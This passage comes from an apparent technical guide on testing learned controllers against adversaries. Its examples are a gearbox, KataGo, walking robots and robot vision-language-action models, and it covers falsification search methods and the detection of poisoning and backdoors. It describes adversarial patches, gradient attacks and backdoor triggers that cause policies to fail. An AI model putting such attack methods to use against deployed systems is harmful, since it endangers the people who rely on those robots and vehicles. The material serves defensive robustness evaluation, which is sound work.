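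A controller can meet a stricter target in ordinary tests and still be open to attack. If the team had required a violation rate below 10⁻⁵, it would have found the problem, because 300,000 test upshifts would produce about 17 violations at the original rate of one in 17,000. Suppose the team then lowers the threshold to 5,710 RPM. By the same calculation, the benign rate drops to about 1 in 600,000, well within the target. At 6,000 RPM, though, the adversary's reading is still 5,700, so the attack still works every time. A threshold of 5,650 would stop it, but the team would find that number by calculating the worst case, not by running more tests.

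In the same example, a badly calibrated sensor that always reads 4.5% low would meet AP3 and cause a violation on every upshift, even without an adversary. A thousand upshifts in one car all test the same sensor, so they are not independent trials for the whole fleet.

### A Go program with a superhuman record

An invented example proves only that such a controller is possible, not that controllers people have actually trained have such weaknesses. Some of the most thorough evidence about trained controllers comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups.

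*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor (GPU). Before each move, a neural network suggests continuations and a search explores them. The number of visits measures how much it searches, and the researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they found.

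Go is an unusual test because every opponent is already trying to win. But the opponents KataGo had faced were trying to play good Go, and none had trained against it specifically. The researchers' adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side's moves. It had gray-box access, meaning it could submit any board position to KataGo's network and see the output, but could not read the network's weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

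The first adversary needed about 20 GPU-days of training, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then gave KataGo a hard-coded rule against such passes, and this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

A second adversary, trained against the version with the rule, learned a different strategy in which it lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

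The second adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. KataGo's average strength was therefore a poor guide to its worst case, even though both are measured by winning. Its own estimates also gave little warning. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo put its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

A human can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

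### Defences that passed the old test

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This worked well against the attack they had seen, and the original adversary won none of 50 games against a later network that used only 32 visits. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its true win rate is about 6%.

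Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for about 1,155 GPU-days, against networks that had received this extra training. It won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, a setting that should have made KataGo harder to beat. The 6% bound was correct only for the old adversary.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more systematically. The first was the developers' own method, which they had since extended to more positions. For the second, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the original design caused the vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each of the three resulting systems.

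| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from several adversaries, so the win rates don't show directly how much extra search helps. Nearly all the adversaries used some variant of the ring. The 91% in the first row came from a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. That adversary needed 6% of the computing power used to train its target.

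After nine rounds, the retrained program beat all the earlier adversaries in the series and lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained on. A team that ran a library of known attacks before every release would have approved this program. Such a library is a much better test than random play, but it is still a fixed distribution, so its result applies only to the attacks in it. It does not cover an adaptive attack, which someone designs with knowledge of the defence.

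The defences did help. One adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, despite 1,401 GPU-days of training. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute and that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. They had expected Go to be a favourable case, though, because the program is far better than any human and the attacker can only make legal moves, advantages that a car's controller lacks.

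### Walking robots

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked learned controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about as much as a person. They first targeted a simple policy that walks without seeing the ground. In simulation, they commanded the robot to walk forward on flat terrain at 0.4 metres per second and applied four standard tests: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum force in random directions, and a short random impact. The force never exceeded 100 newtons along either axis. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials.

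They then trained an adversary to choose the pushes within the same limit. The robot fell every time.

The rule of three puts the failure rate under random pushes at no more than 0.3%, so the comparison resembles the gearbox example, except that this policy came from an ordinary open-source training program. The pushes in both tests were the same size but differed in timing and direction, which the adversary could match to the robot's movements because it received the same measurements as the policy, including the position and speed of every joint.

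Few people found the weakness by hand. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had a joystick and five minutes to topple the simulated robot, and three succeeded. The fastest of them needed four seconds on average. An adversary with comparable restrictions, which had no joint measurements and could change its push only five times a second, needed 1.4 seconds. Manual testing by experts is therefore weak evidence that no attack exists.

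The second target was a much more robust policy that a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. This policy rarely fails in the field. The adversary could change the walking commands by up to half a metre per second and add an error of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its own tilt. The attack toppled the robot on flat ground in simulation. The real robot also lost its balance, and an automatic stop ended the run to prevent damage. When the researchers reduced the tilt error to 2°, the robot stayed up in both cases.

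A tilt error of three degrees is realistic, because the robot's ordinary error on a flat indoor floor, measured with motion capture, already peaked at almost 3°. As in the gearbox, each false value was of a size that the sensors produce by themselves. Within the limits, the adversary could not make this policy fail with commands, tilt errors or pushes on the feet alone, but it could with any two of the three. A team that tests one channel at a time could therefore miss the attack.

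A common way to make such policies more robust is domain randomisation, which varies friction, loads, noise and pushes at random during training. A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons survived stronger attacks than one trained without them, but a learned adversary limited to the same force still toppled it in simulation. Random pushes almost never form the sequence an adversary would choose, so the policy gets little practice against it.

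The outcome was better here than in Go. After Shi and colleagues retrained the tougher policy with the adversary present 5% of the time, newly trained adversaries could no longer make it fall, in simulation or on the real robot, even with tilt errors of up to 5°. This is good evidence, but only about one search method and one attack budget. Shi and colleagues had also retrained the simple policy against pushes from one side only, and a new adversary made it fall again by pushing from the other side.

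### Robots that follow spoken or written instructions

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that take camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the bread in the basket", and output a robot arm's movements. An adversary can therefore try to influence them with an object in the camera's view.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) has the most useful experiment for comparing benign and hostile conditions. It tested OpenVLA, an openly available model, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the tasks with nothing added to the scene and 39.5% with an ordinary printed patch in view. It failed 86.0% when attackers had optimised the patch without access to the model's internals, and 100% when they had full access.

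A benign test might include something like the ordinary patch, an unfamiliar object left on the table. That patch added 16 percentage points to the failure rate, and adversarial design added another 46.5. A tester who tried only ordinary clutter would have seen some loss of performance but badly underestimated how often an object designed by an adversary could make the controller fail.

The same work includes a demonstration on a real robot arm that was placing a slice of bread in a basket. When someone held the printed patch in front of the camera, the arm moved to a position the attackers had chosen and stayed there. It resumed the task when the patch was removed and stopped again when the patch came back. A single task gives no failure rate, but the repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation.

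Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres to attack two models, Pi0 and RDT, in 13 simulated two-armed tasks. They could see only the models' outputs, and computing the pattern took about a week on one powerful graphics processor. The ball, placed at random positions on the table, reduced the average success rate by 31.2% to 39.9%. In scenes with random lighting and clutter, which are presumably harder even without the ball, success fell to about 2%. They also report that 81% to 82% of the effect carried over to a real two-armed robot.

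One patch can affect several models. The attack in *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) disrupted five different policies in simulation, including some whose internals the attackers had not used, and printed copies disrupted a real robot. An attacker could choose which object the robot would mishandle by moving the same patch next to it, without computing a new pattern.

Some robot studies include too few test runs to support much, even without an adversary. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), a humanoid robot, presumably simulated, reached its goal in all eight runs without interference. Eight clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 31%, at 95% confidence. Attacks on the robot's sensors and motor commands then disrupted 30 of 40 runs. The study's defence also succeeded in all eight of its runs without an attack, but it rescued only 11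 of 90 runs with attacks that had worked against the undefended robot.

### Whether the attackers are realistic

A sceptical engineer could accept all these results and still object that no real adversary has such access. Researchers in the field raise this objection too. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) write in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* that existing attacks "assume unfettered access to the training environment or the agent's policy interfaces", which attackers rarely have in practice. Wang and Liu (2025) object in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* that most attacks on observations need real-time access to the agent. An adversary who can rewrite a robot's measurements fifty times a second could probably do more harm by easier means.

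Researchers have responded by giving the adversary less knowledge and control. In Jiang and colleagues' simulated games, such as a wrestling match between two humanoids, the adversary can only move its own player. It doesn't know the opponent's design or parameters and cannot alter what the opponent observes. Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier attacks of this kind. Their adversary still sees everything its opponent sees, which would be a strong assumption if the opponent were a car.

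Wang and Liu let the adversary act only once, before the run begins, and only make changes that could occur without an adversary. In a simulated cooking game, it may leave an onion or a dish on a counter or put onions in a pot. These changes significantly reduced the scores of widely used learning agents. This adversary resembles Al-Eryani's truthful adversary because the onion really is on the counter, but it needs full knowledge of the policy to decide where to put the onion.

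*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests an adversary that sees only the first few frames of a task, designs one patch from them and leaves it in place. Earlier patch attacks had used a recording of the entire task. On LIBERO's long tasks, which can last 520 steps, OpenVLA failed 71.0% of the time with a patch based on the first ten frames and 89.1% with one based on forty. On tasks that test spatial relations, the failure rates were 33.4% and 72.4%. The adversary needs information from inside the model to compute the patch, but OpenVLA is public, so anyone can obtain that information. The paper also reports disruption on physical robots.

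These studies suggest separating the access that an adversary needs to design an attack from the access it needs to carry it out:

| Study | Needed to design the attack | Needed to carry it out | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gleave and colleagues | Queries to a copy of the program | Legal moves in a game | Go software, including a public server |
| Shi and colleagues, tougher policy | A simulator and the policy's measurements | Control of the commands and the tilt estimate | Simulation and a real robot |
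| Yang and colleagues | Outputs of the models in a simulator | A ball on the table | Simulation and a real robot |
| Wang, Han and colleagues | Information from inside the model, the first frames of the task | A patch in view of the camera | Simulation and a real robot |
| Jiang and colleagues | Games against the target, both sides' observations | Moves of the adversary's own player | Simulation |
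| Wang and Liu | Full knowledge of the policy | Objects placed before the start | Simulation |

In every row except that of Shi and colleagues, an ordinary person in the same room or game could carry out the attack. Designing the attack is harder, but an attacker can do that elsewhere on a bought or downloaded copy, so the objection about access is much weaker for products on sale.

An adversary without a copy of the policy may still be able to reconstruct it. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), a paper on drone navigation, concedes that the attack it studies requires knowledge of the drone's policy, but argues that an attacker could approximate the policy by imitation, using the position and velocity that aircraft broadcast without encryption. Such a copy would be imperfect, and attacks developed on imperfect copies are weaker against the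 original. When Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried their KataGo adversary unchanged on two other strong Go programs, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games.

The objection is therefore right that attacks succeed less often when the adversary has less access. Before copying a 100% failure rate from a paper into a safety case, a team should check that the paper's adversary matches its own threat model. Shi and colleagues' adversary, which has rapid control over the tilt estimate, is more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting what a vandal would do. But a benign test still provides no evidence about how the controller would perform against an adversary.

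It is also tempting to combine the two failure rates into one. If a share q of upshifts takes place under attack, the overall rate is

(1 − q) p + q p_B,

assuming that attackers do as well as the budget allows. In the gearbox example p is 0.000057 and p_B is 1, so attacks cause more violations than noise as soon as more than about one upshift in 17,000 is under attack. For an insurer this is a sensible calculation. Its weak point is q, which no test of the controller can measure and which does not stay constant. GPS signal losses in IATA's data, for example, rose sharply between 2021 and 2024, and once the ring attack on KataGo was public, other players used it to beat several other top Go programs. Cars of the same model also share a policy. Noise would over-rev their engines one at a time, on unrelated days, but a working attack on one of them is likely to work on all the others.

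## Searching for a successful attack before deployment

Benign tests don't show how many runs an attack within the budget could spoil, so a team has to look for such attacks before release. Engineers call this adversarial testing. Researchers who work on mathematical proofs about software usually call it falsification, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) defines as showing that some starting state leads to a run that breaks the specification. One example is enough, so the search doesn't have to cover every case, and it needs fewer assumptions about the system than a proof does.

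### The procedure, on the gearbox

Before the search, the team sets the safety property and the attack budget from the threat model. If it waits until it has results, it may shrink the budget until the controller passes. The property is most useful when expressed as a margin. For requirement R3, the margin is 6,000 RPM minus the highest engine speed in the run. A negative margin is a violation, and a small positive one shows that the search is getting close to a violation.

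Next, the team chooses a search method and runs it on a frozen copy of the controller, so that every run attacks the same policy. If the controller learns online, the result holds only for the frozen version.

Take the policy that shifts up when the reading reaches 5,750 RPM, with the true speed rising by 50 RPM between readings. A very simple search holds the sensor error constant for a whole run and tries every whole percentage from −5% to +5%. Some of the eleven results are:

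| Constant sensor error | True speed at the upshift | Margin for R3 |
|---|---|---|
| +5% | 5,500 RPM | 500 RPM |
| 0% | 5,750 RPM | 250 RPM |
| −2% | 5,900 RPM | 100 RPM |
| −4% | 6,000 RPM | 0 RPM |
| −5% | 6,100 RPM | −100 RPM (violation) |

Eleven runs find the violation that 1,000 random trials would probably miss. The margin also shrinks steadily as the runs approach the violation, so a team that started at zero error would soon know which direction to try.

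This search covers only constant errors, so the team strengthens it. Suppose that shifting from second to third gear divides the engine speed by 1.6, and that the policy shifts back down if the reading in third is below 3,270 RPM. With a constant error, the first reading after an upshift is always at least 5,750 / 1.6, or about 3,594 RPM, so the car stays in third. But an adversary can hold the reading 5% high until the car shifts up at a true 5,500 RPM, and 5% low afterwards. The true engine speed is then about 3,438 RPM but the reading is 3,266, so the car shifts straight back down, which breaks the rule against shifting again too quickly. A search that lets the error change once, at the gear change, needs at most 11 × 11 = 121 runs to find this attack.

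The team keeps giving the search more effort and freedom until the worst margin stops getting worse. It then reports the result along with the number of runs, the amount of computing, the access it had to the controller, the methods it used, and how the worst margin changed during the search. Readers need these details because finding no violation is weak evidence of safety after eleven runs and stronger evidence after a million.

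Software can do much of the routine work. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that wraps a simulator's functions for starting and advancing a run, so that a tester can alter the starting conditions or the observations without rewriting the simulator. The paper treats random noise as a special type of adversarial attack. This is reasonable in that an adversary could also produce noise within the budget, but testing with random noise is still a very weak way to search for a successful attack.

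### Following the gradient

If the policy is a neural network and the tester can read its weights, calculus offers a cheap search. The tester defines a loss L that grows as the policy is pushed away from the action it would normally choose. The gradient of L with respect to the observation o shows how L responds to a small change in each measurement. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

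õ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒ L).

Here ε is the attack budget, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each measurement, so every measurement moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes several smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and bringing the result back within the budget if it exceeds it. Another variant changes only the few measurements with the most influence, which suits an adversary who controls one or two sensors.

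These attacks are usually computed one moment at a time, but the harm may come much later in the run. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that disturbances compound along a run and describes variants that use the critic, a network that predicts future reward, to choose disturbances that do more lasting damage.

The gearbox's table has no useful gradient, because a slightly different reading normally leads to the same action. Searching for attacks on controllers like this requires methods that only need to run the controller.

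### Training an opponent

A second learning agent can act as the adversary if it is rewarded when the controller does badly. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020), Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden tried this on two neural networks that drive a car behind another on a simulated highway. One had learned by imitating example driving and the other by reinforcement learning, and both were meant to stay two seconds behind the car in front.

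The adversary drove the car in front. Every 40 milliseconds it received the follower's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed and the gap in seconds, and chose its own acceleration. Its reward was one divided by the gap, capped at 100, so the reward rose as the follower came closer. It had no information about the inside of either network and falsified nothing, which makes it a truthful adversary in Al-Eryani's sense.

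Kuutti and his co-authors limited the adversary's acceleration and speed to what a driver might plausibly do. In an earlier study, the adversary was unconstrained and learned to hit the target from behind at high speed. Such a collision shows little about the target's driving.

Both networks had already passed ten-hour simulated tests of ordinary driving and emergency manoeuvres without a collision. The imitation network looked safer, because its gap to the car in front never fell below 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 for the reinforcement learning network. But in 50,000 episodes of up to five minutes against each network, the adversary caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation network and 16 with the reinforcement learning network. The imitation network kept accelerating whenever the gap was above two seconds, even while the car in front was braking hard.

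The 16 collisions also suggest that the result depends on how long the search runs. All happened when the adversary could drive faster than any car the network had met in training. In one of the two speed ranges where this was possible, the first collision came on average after 2,451 of 2,500 training episodes. If Kuutti and colleagues had stopped at 2,000, they would probably have reported no collisions in that range, and there is no evidence that the search had stopped improving by 2,500.

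Each adversary also tended to converge on one way of causing a crash, and that way differed between training runs, so a team should train several adversaries.

Reinforcement learning can also train an adversary to alter observations, as in the SA-RL and PA-AD attacks described in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025). Unlike a single gradient step, a learned adversary can plan ahead. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), some earlier defences proved not robust enough when researchers tried stronger attacks, but policies trained in alternation with a learned adversary can withstand strong attacks.

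### Searching over scenarios with a surrogate

When each simulation is slow, it is worth putting more effort into choosing which one to run next. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses a surrogate to make this choice. The surrogate is a fast statistical model that predicts the safety margin of scenarios not yet simulated. A scenario z is a list of numbers, which can include road friction, starting speed or the error in each sensor reading.

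The search begins with a few simulations and fits the surrogate to their margins. For every other scenario, the surrogate gives a predicted margin m(z) and an uncertainty σ(z). The next simulation is the scenario with the smallest value of

m(z) − κ σ(z),

where κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. This favours scenarios that look dangerous and scenarios that the search knows little about. After each simulation the search updates the surrogate and chooses again.

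In one experiment, a car with a simple hand-written controller had to stop before an obstacle 5 metres away. The sensor could report any position between 4.5 and 5.5 metres at each of 100 time steps, so the search had to choose 100 false readings together. With 250 simulations per attempt, the surrogate search found more collisions than random testing did, and its worst collision went about twice as far past the obstacle. On a learned controller for a simulated robot arm, 200 random tests found no violation in some of the ten attempts, while the surrogate search did better in all ten.

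The way the team writes the property affects how well the search works. A rule such as "the arm reaches the target or does not rotate too much" combines two margins by taking the larger, which creates a kink in the function the surrogate must learn. In a small mathematical example, a search using one surrogate for the combined function missed the worst point in 5 of 15 attempts, while a search using a separate surrogate for each part found it in all 15, usually within about five steps.

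Ghosh and colleagues also prove that if the lowest plausible margin is above zero in every scenario, then with high probability the system is safe in all of them. They call such a system verified. The proof assumes that each margin varies smoothly with the scenario, and the team must specify in advance how smoothly. A learned policy that changes its action abruptly at a threshold may break that assumption.

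Surrogates are one of several options. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) describes using the cross-entropy method to search for failures of braking and cruise control systems. The method repeatedly samples scenarios and concentrates on the worst ones. The paper's own approach adds the failures it finds to the training scenarios for ships that must follow traffic rules. A team that retrains on failures in this way needs to search again afterwards, as the retrained Go programs showed.

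### Learning from weaker versions

All these searches work poorly when failures are very rare and a run only shows whether the controller failed, not how close it came to failing. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) address this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by using data from training, when the controller was worse and failed more often.

During the controller's training, the researchers record each starting condition, which version of the controller faced it, and whether that version failed. They train a network on these records to predict the chance of failure. To search for a failure, they draw many starting conditions, run the finished controller only on the one with the highest predicted chance, and repeat until the controller fails.

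They tried this on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and on a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell. Five agents learned each task. The table gives the median number of runs needed to find one failure.

| Task | Random testing | Search guided by weaker versions |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 runs. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, more than training took. The random search took about 77 hours. The search guided by the predictor took 6 minutes, after 70 minutes to train the predictor.

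The same predictor can speed up an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. The tester runs difficult starting conditions more often and gives each run less weight to compensate. If a condition comes up ten times as often as it naturally would, each of its runs counts one tenth as much. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95% confidence.

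That is still the benign rate. The adversary could choose only among starting conditions drawn from the same distribution as the random tests, and could not touch a sensor or push the humanoid. The method is very good at finding rare natural failures, but a search for p_B must give the adversary every capability in the threat model. The method also relies on weaker versions of the controller failing in similar ways to the final one, which is not always true.

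### What an unsuccessful search shows

Let A be the set of attacks that a search has tried, all of them within the budget B. The search measures

p_A = E[ max F(w, a) over all a in A ],

and p_A can never be larger than p_B, because the best attack in A is also available in B. A search therefore gives a lower bound on vulnerability. If it makes the controller fail in 30% of runs, the true figure is at least about 30%, allowing for sampling error. If it finds nothing, the bound is zero, which everyone knew already.

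An unsuccessful search is some evidence that the controller is robust, and stronger evidence if the same search often succeeds against controllers known to be vulnerable. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues warn in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019) that weak adversaries create a false sense of security. Many image classifiers that had looked robust scored essentially 0% against stronger attacks. Kohli and colleagues also note that no amount of testing can formally guarantee how a system will behave.

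### Telling a robust controller from a poor search

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) reports one of the larger recent comparisons. It covers six agents trained on two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway, and tests 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, with 600 runs each. A score of 1.0 means that the agent earned as much reward as it did without an attack.

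The most obvious danger is using an attack that is too weak. A spacecraft agent trained with an algorithm called SAC scored 0.967 under the one-step gradient attack, which looks almost harmless, but 0.590 under the ten-step version. A team that tried only the one-step attack would have badly overestimated the agent's robustness. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that a truly robust model should not perform much worse when a reasonable one-step attack is replaced by a stronger one.

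For another spacecraft agent, a neural-network version of Q-learning, the order was reversed. The one-step attack lowered the score to 0.793, while the ten-step attack lowered it only to 0.848. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step is enough to cross a decision boundary, which would explain equal scores but not why ten steps do less damage. The attack settings may explain the difference, since each of the ten steps is only a tenth of the budget and the attack reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten go in the same direction.

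A reversal like this can also mean that the gradient is obstructed. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains that a model's gradients can be missing, tiny or noisy, by design or by accident. Gradient attacks then fail even though another method could find harmful inputs. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) lists three checks: attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one, attacks with full access should beat attacks borrowed from another model, and robustness should fall towards zero when the budget becomes very large. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that attacks made for one reinforcement learning algorithm can also work on others, so borrowed attacks are often easy to get.

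The third check would be useful for one of the highway agents. It scored 1.000 under every attack and defence, even with a defence that distorted the observations enough to lower another highway agent's score by more than 80%. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the highway task is largely robust to attack. But an agent would also score 1.000 if it did the same thing whatever it observed, or if the attack never reached it. Raising the error far above any realistic budget would help distinguish these explanations.

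Their best defence on the spacecraft task averages the last three observations, and it raised the SAC agent from 0.590 to 0.752 under the ten-step attack. But the software calculates each attack from the policy alone and applies the defence afterwards. An adversary who knew about the averaging could keep the false readings similar from one step to the next, so that averaging would not remove them.

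*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that tests without adaptive attacks are of very limited use. It advises evaluators to work out why a defence might stop existing attacks and then design attacks that get around it. It also says that attacks very often fail because of a correctable mistake in applying them. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes such a case, in which a classifier defence called Sabre failed after a single line of code was corrected. Sabre's developers had treated attacks designed against their own defence as outside the scope of their paper. They had also left out attacks that do not use gradients, saying that their threat model covered only gradient-based ones. But a threat model should limit what an adversary can reach and change, because nobody can limit which algorithm it uses.

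The simulator may also leave out the channel an adversary would use. The experiments by Kuutti and Uesato included no false sensor readings, so even the network with only 16 collisions could be easy to fool through its sensors. When a channel is missing or disconnected, the results stay the same at every budget. The simplest check is to run an attack that has to succeed if the channel works. If the gearbox still shifts on time when the tester fixes the engine-speed reading at 1,000 RPM, the false reading is not reaching the policy.

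| Mistake | How it shows in the results | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | Success keeps rising with more steps, runs or restarts | Add effort until the worst margin stops changing |
| Obstructed gradient | One step beats many, or a borrowed attack beats full access | Repeat the search with a method that needs no gradient |
| Attack not adapted to the defence | The defence stops known attacks, but the search never took it into account | Attack the controller and the defence together |
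| Missing channel | Results do not change even at an absurd budget | Plant an attack that has to succeed |

Passing all four checks makes an unsuccessful search more credible. It doesn't turn the lower bound into an upper one.

### Counting unsafe inputs instead

For a small enough controller, a tool can examine the whole input space instead of searching it for attacks. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses this to calculate the "adversarial rate", the share of the input space in which the controller's action breaks a stated safety rule.

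Their tool, ProVe, takes a box of inputs, such as all engine speeds between two limits, and calculates bounds on what the network can output anywhere in that box. If the bounds show that every input in the box is safe, or that every input is unsafe, the tool records the answer. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the check on each part, down to a chosen precision. The adversarial rate is the total size of the unsafe boxes divided by the size of the whole input space.

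The researchers tested 25 versions of an agent that moves around a grid and must not step towards an obstacle it has detected. Each version took about 120,000 actions without colliding. ProVe still found unsafe inputs for all of them, with average adversarial rates between 0.05% and 0.09%. When the researchers started runs near those inputs, the agents collided in roughly 1% to 2% of cases. For a more realistic simulated robot that navigates without a map, the collision rate rose from 1% or 2% to between 17% and 23%.

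The unsafe inputs differed between agents, even when only the random starting weights differed. For the navigation robot, inputs that were dangerous for one agent hardly raised the collision rate of the others. The unsafe regions also moved during training, sometimes within 20 updates. This is a problem for the search guided by weaker versions of a controller, which works only if the versions fail in similar ways. Perhaps a sharp bend is hard for every version of a racing driver, while the faults that Corsi and colleagues counted are specific to particular weights. A team also can't assume that the result of a search holds for a retrained controller.

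The computation needed for counting grows so fast with network size that the researchers sometimes use a faster approximation, which is unreliable when the rate is below about 1%. The networks in the main experiments had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The rules also apply to one action at a time, so a controller could follow all of them and still get into trouble over a longer sequence.

The adversarial rate also differs from the probability of failure. At a true speed of 6,000 RPM, the gearbox's engine-speed reading can be anywhere from 5,700 to 6,300, and the policy wrongly delays the upshift if the reading is below 5,750. The unsafe readings span 50 RPM of the 600 RPM range, so the adversarial rate is about 8%. But the engine over-revs on about one upshift in 17,000 with ordinary noise, and on every upshift under attack.

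## Checking whether training or the stored policy was tampered with

Searching for attacks on a finished policy does not establish whether someone altered its training data or the stored policy. AD3 also covers such tampering, because an adversary could have done it and stopped long before anyone tests the car.

### What poisoning does to the gearbox

Poisoning means falsifying the rewards or next states that a learner trains on, or the demonstrations (recorded actions of a human driver or another program) that some learners imitate. The damage lasts until something overwrites it.

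Take the gearbox that keeps learning on the road. For third gear between 5,500 and 5,999 RPM, suppose its table holds 8 for "shift up" and 6 for "stay". An adversary lowers the speed reading after each upshift, so that the update aims at 3 instead of 8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the "shift up" entry after n false updates is

3 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ,

which is 6.28 after four updates and 5.95 after five. From then on the policy prefers to stay in gear, and the engine runs past 6,000 RPM even though every sensor is correct again.

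The learner can recover only by trying an upshift in that range again. If it picks a random action 3% of the time, one decision in 100 is a random upshift. With the engine speed rising by 50 RPM between readings, the learner makes ten decisions in this range during each acceleration, which gives it about a 10% chance of trying an upshift. Ignoring changes to the "stay" entry, the owner can expect about nine over-revs before an untampered upshift raises "shift up" to 6.16 and restores the old behaviour.

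A fault like this shows up in ordinary driving. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the policy behaves normally until a trigger that the adversary chose appears in its input.

### Why validation passes a backdoored policy

*The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) reports on a backdoored agent that plays the video game Boxing. Over 100 games, its average total reward was 52.22 with normal input and −62.69 with the trigger. Anyone who validated it only on normal games would have seen a competent player. *TrojDRL* (2019) also found that backdoored agents had state-of-the-art performance in normal situations. This is to be expected, because an adversary who wants the policy to reach customers has a strong incentive to make it perform well in normal use.

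More validation helps little if the trigger is rare. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the gearbox's table with a neural network with a memory of the last few seconds, and the trigger is a pattern of speeds that ordinary traffic produces once in 10 million upshifts. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ would take 300,000 upshifts without a failure, and a test of that length has about a 3% chance of including the trigger.

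The search methods used before deployment can also miss a backdoor, because the policy's safety margin may not shrink at all until the whole trigger is present.

### Provenance and signatures

The first check is to record where every file came from and sign each file. A digital signature is a number computed from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed since the key's owner signed it. For the gearbox, the team would sign the recorded drives, the simulator, the reward code, the training software, the random seed and the finished policy. Checking signatures takes almost no computing, but protecting the keys and keeping the records complete takes effort.

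*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes two attacks that Vyas and colleagues introduced in 2025. One changes the parameters of a trained policy directly and needs no data. No test of the training data could reveal it, but comparing the policy with a copy signed before the attack would. The other manipulates the rollout buffer, a temporary store of the experience that the learner trains on. Signatures on the original recordings would still match after that attack.

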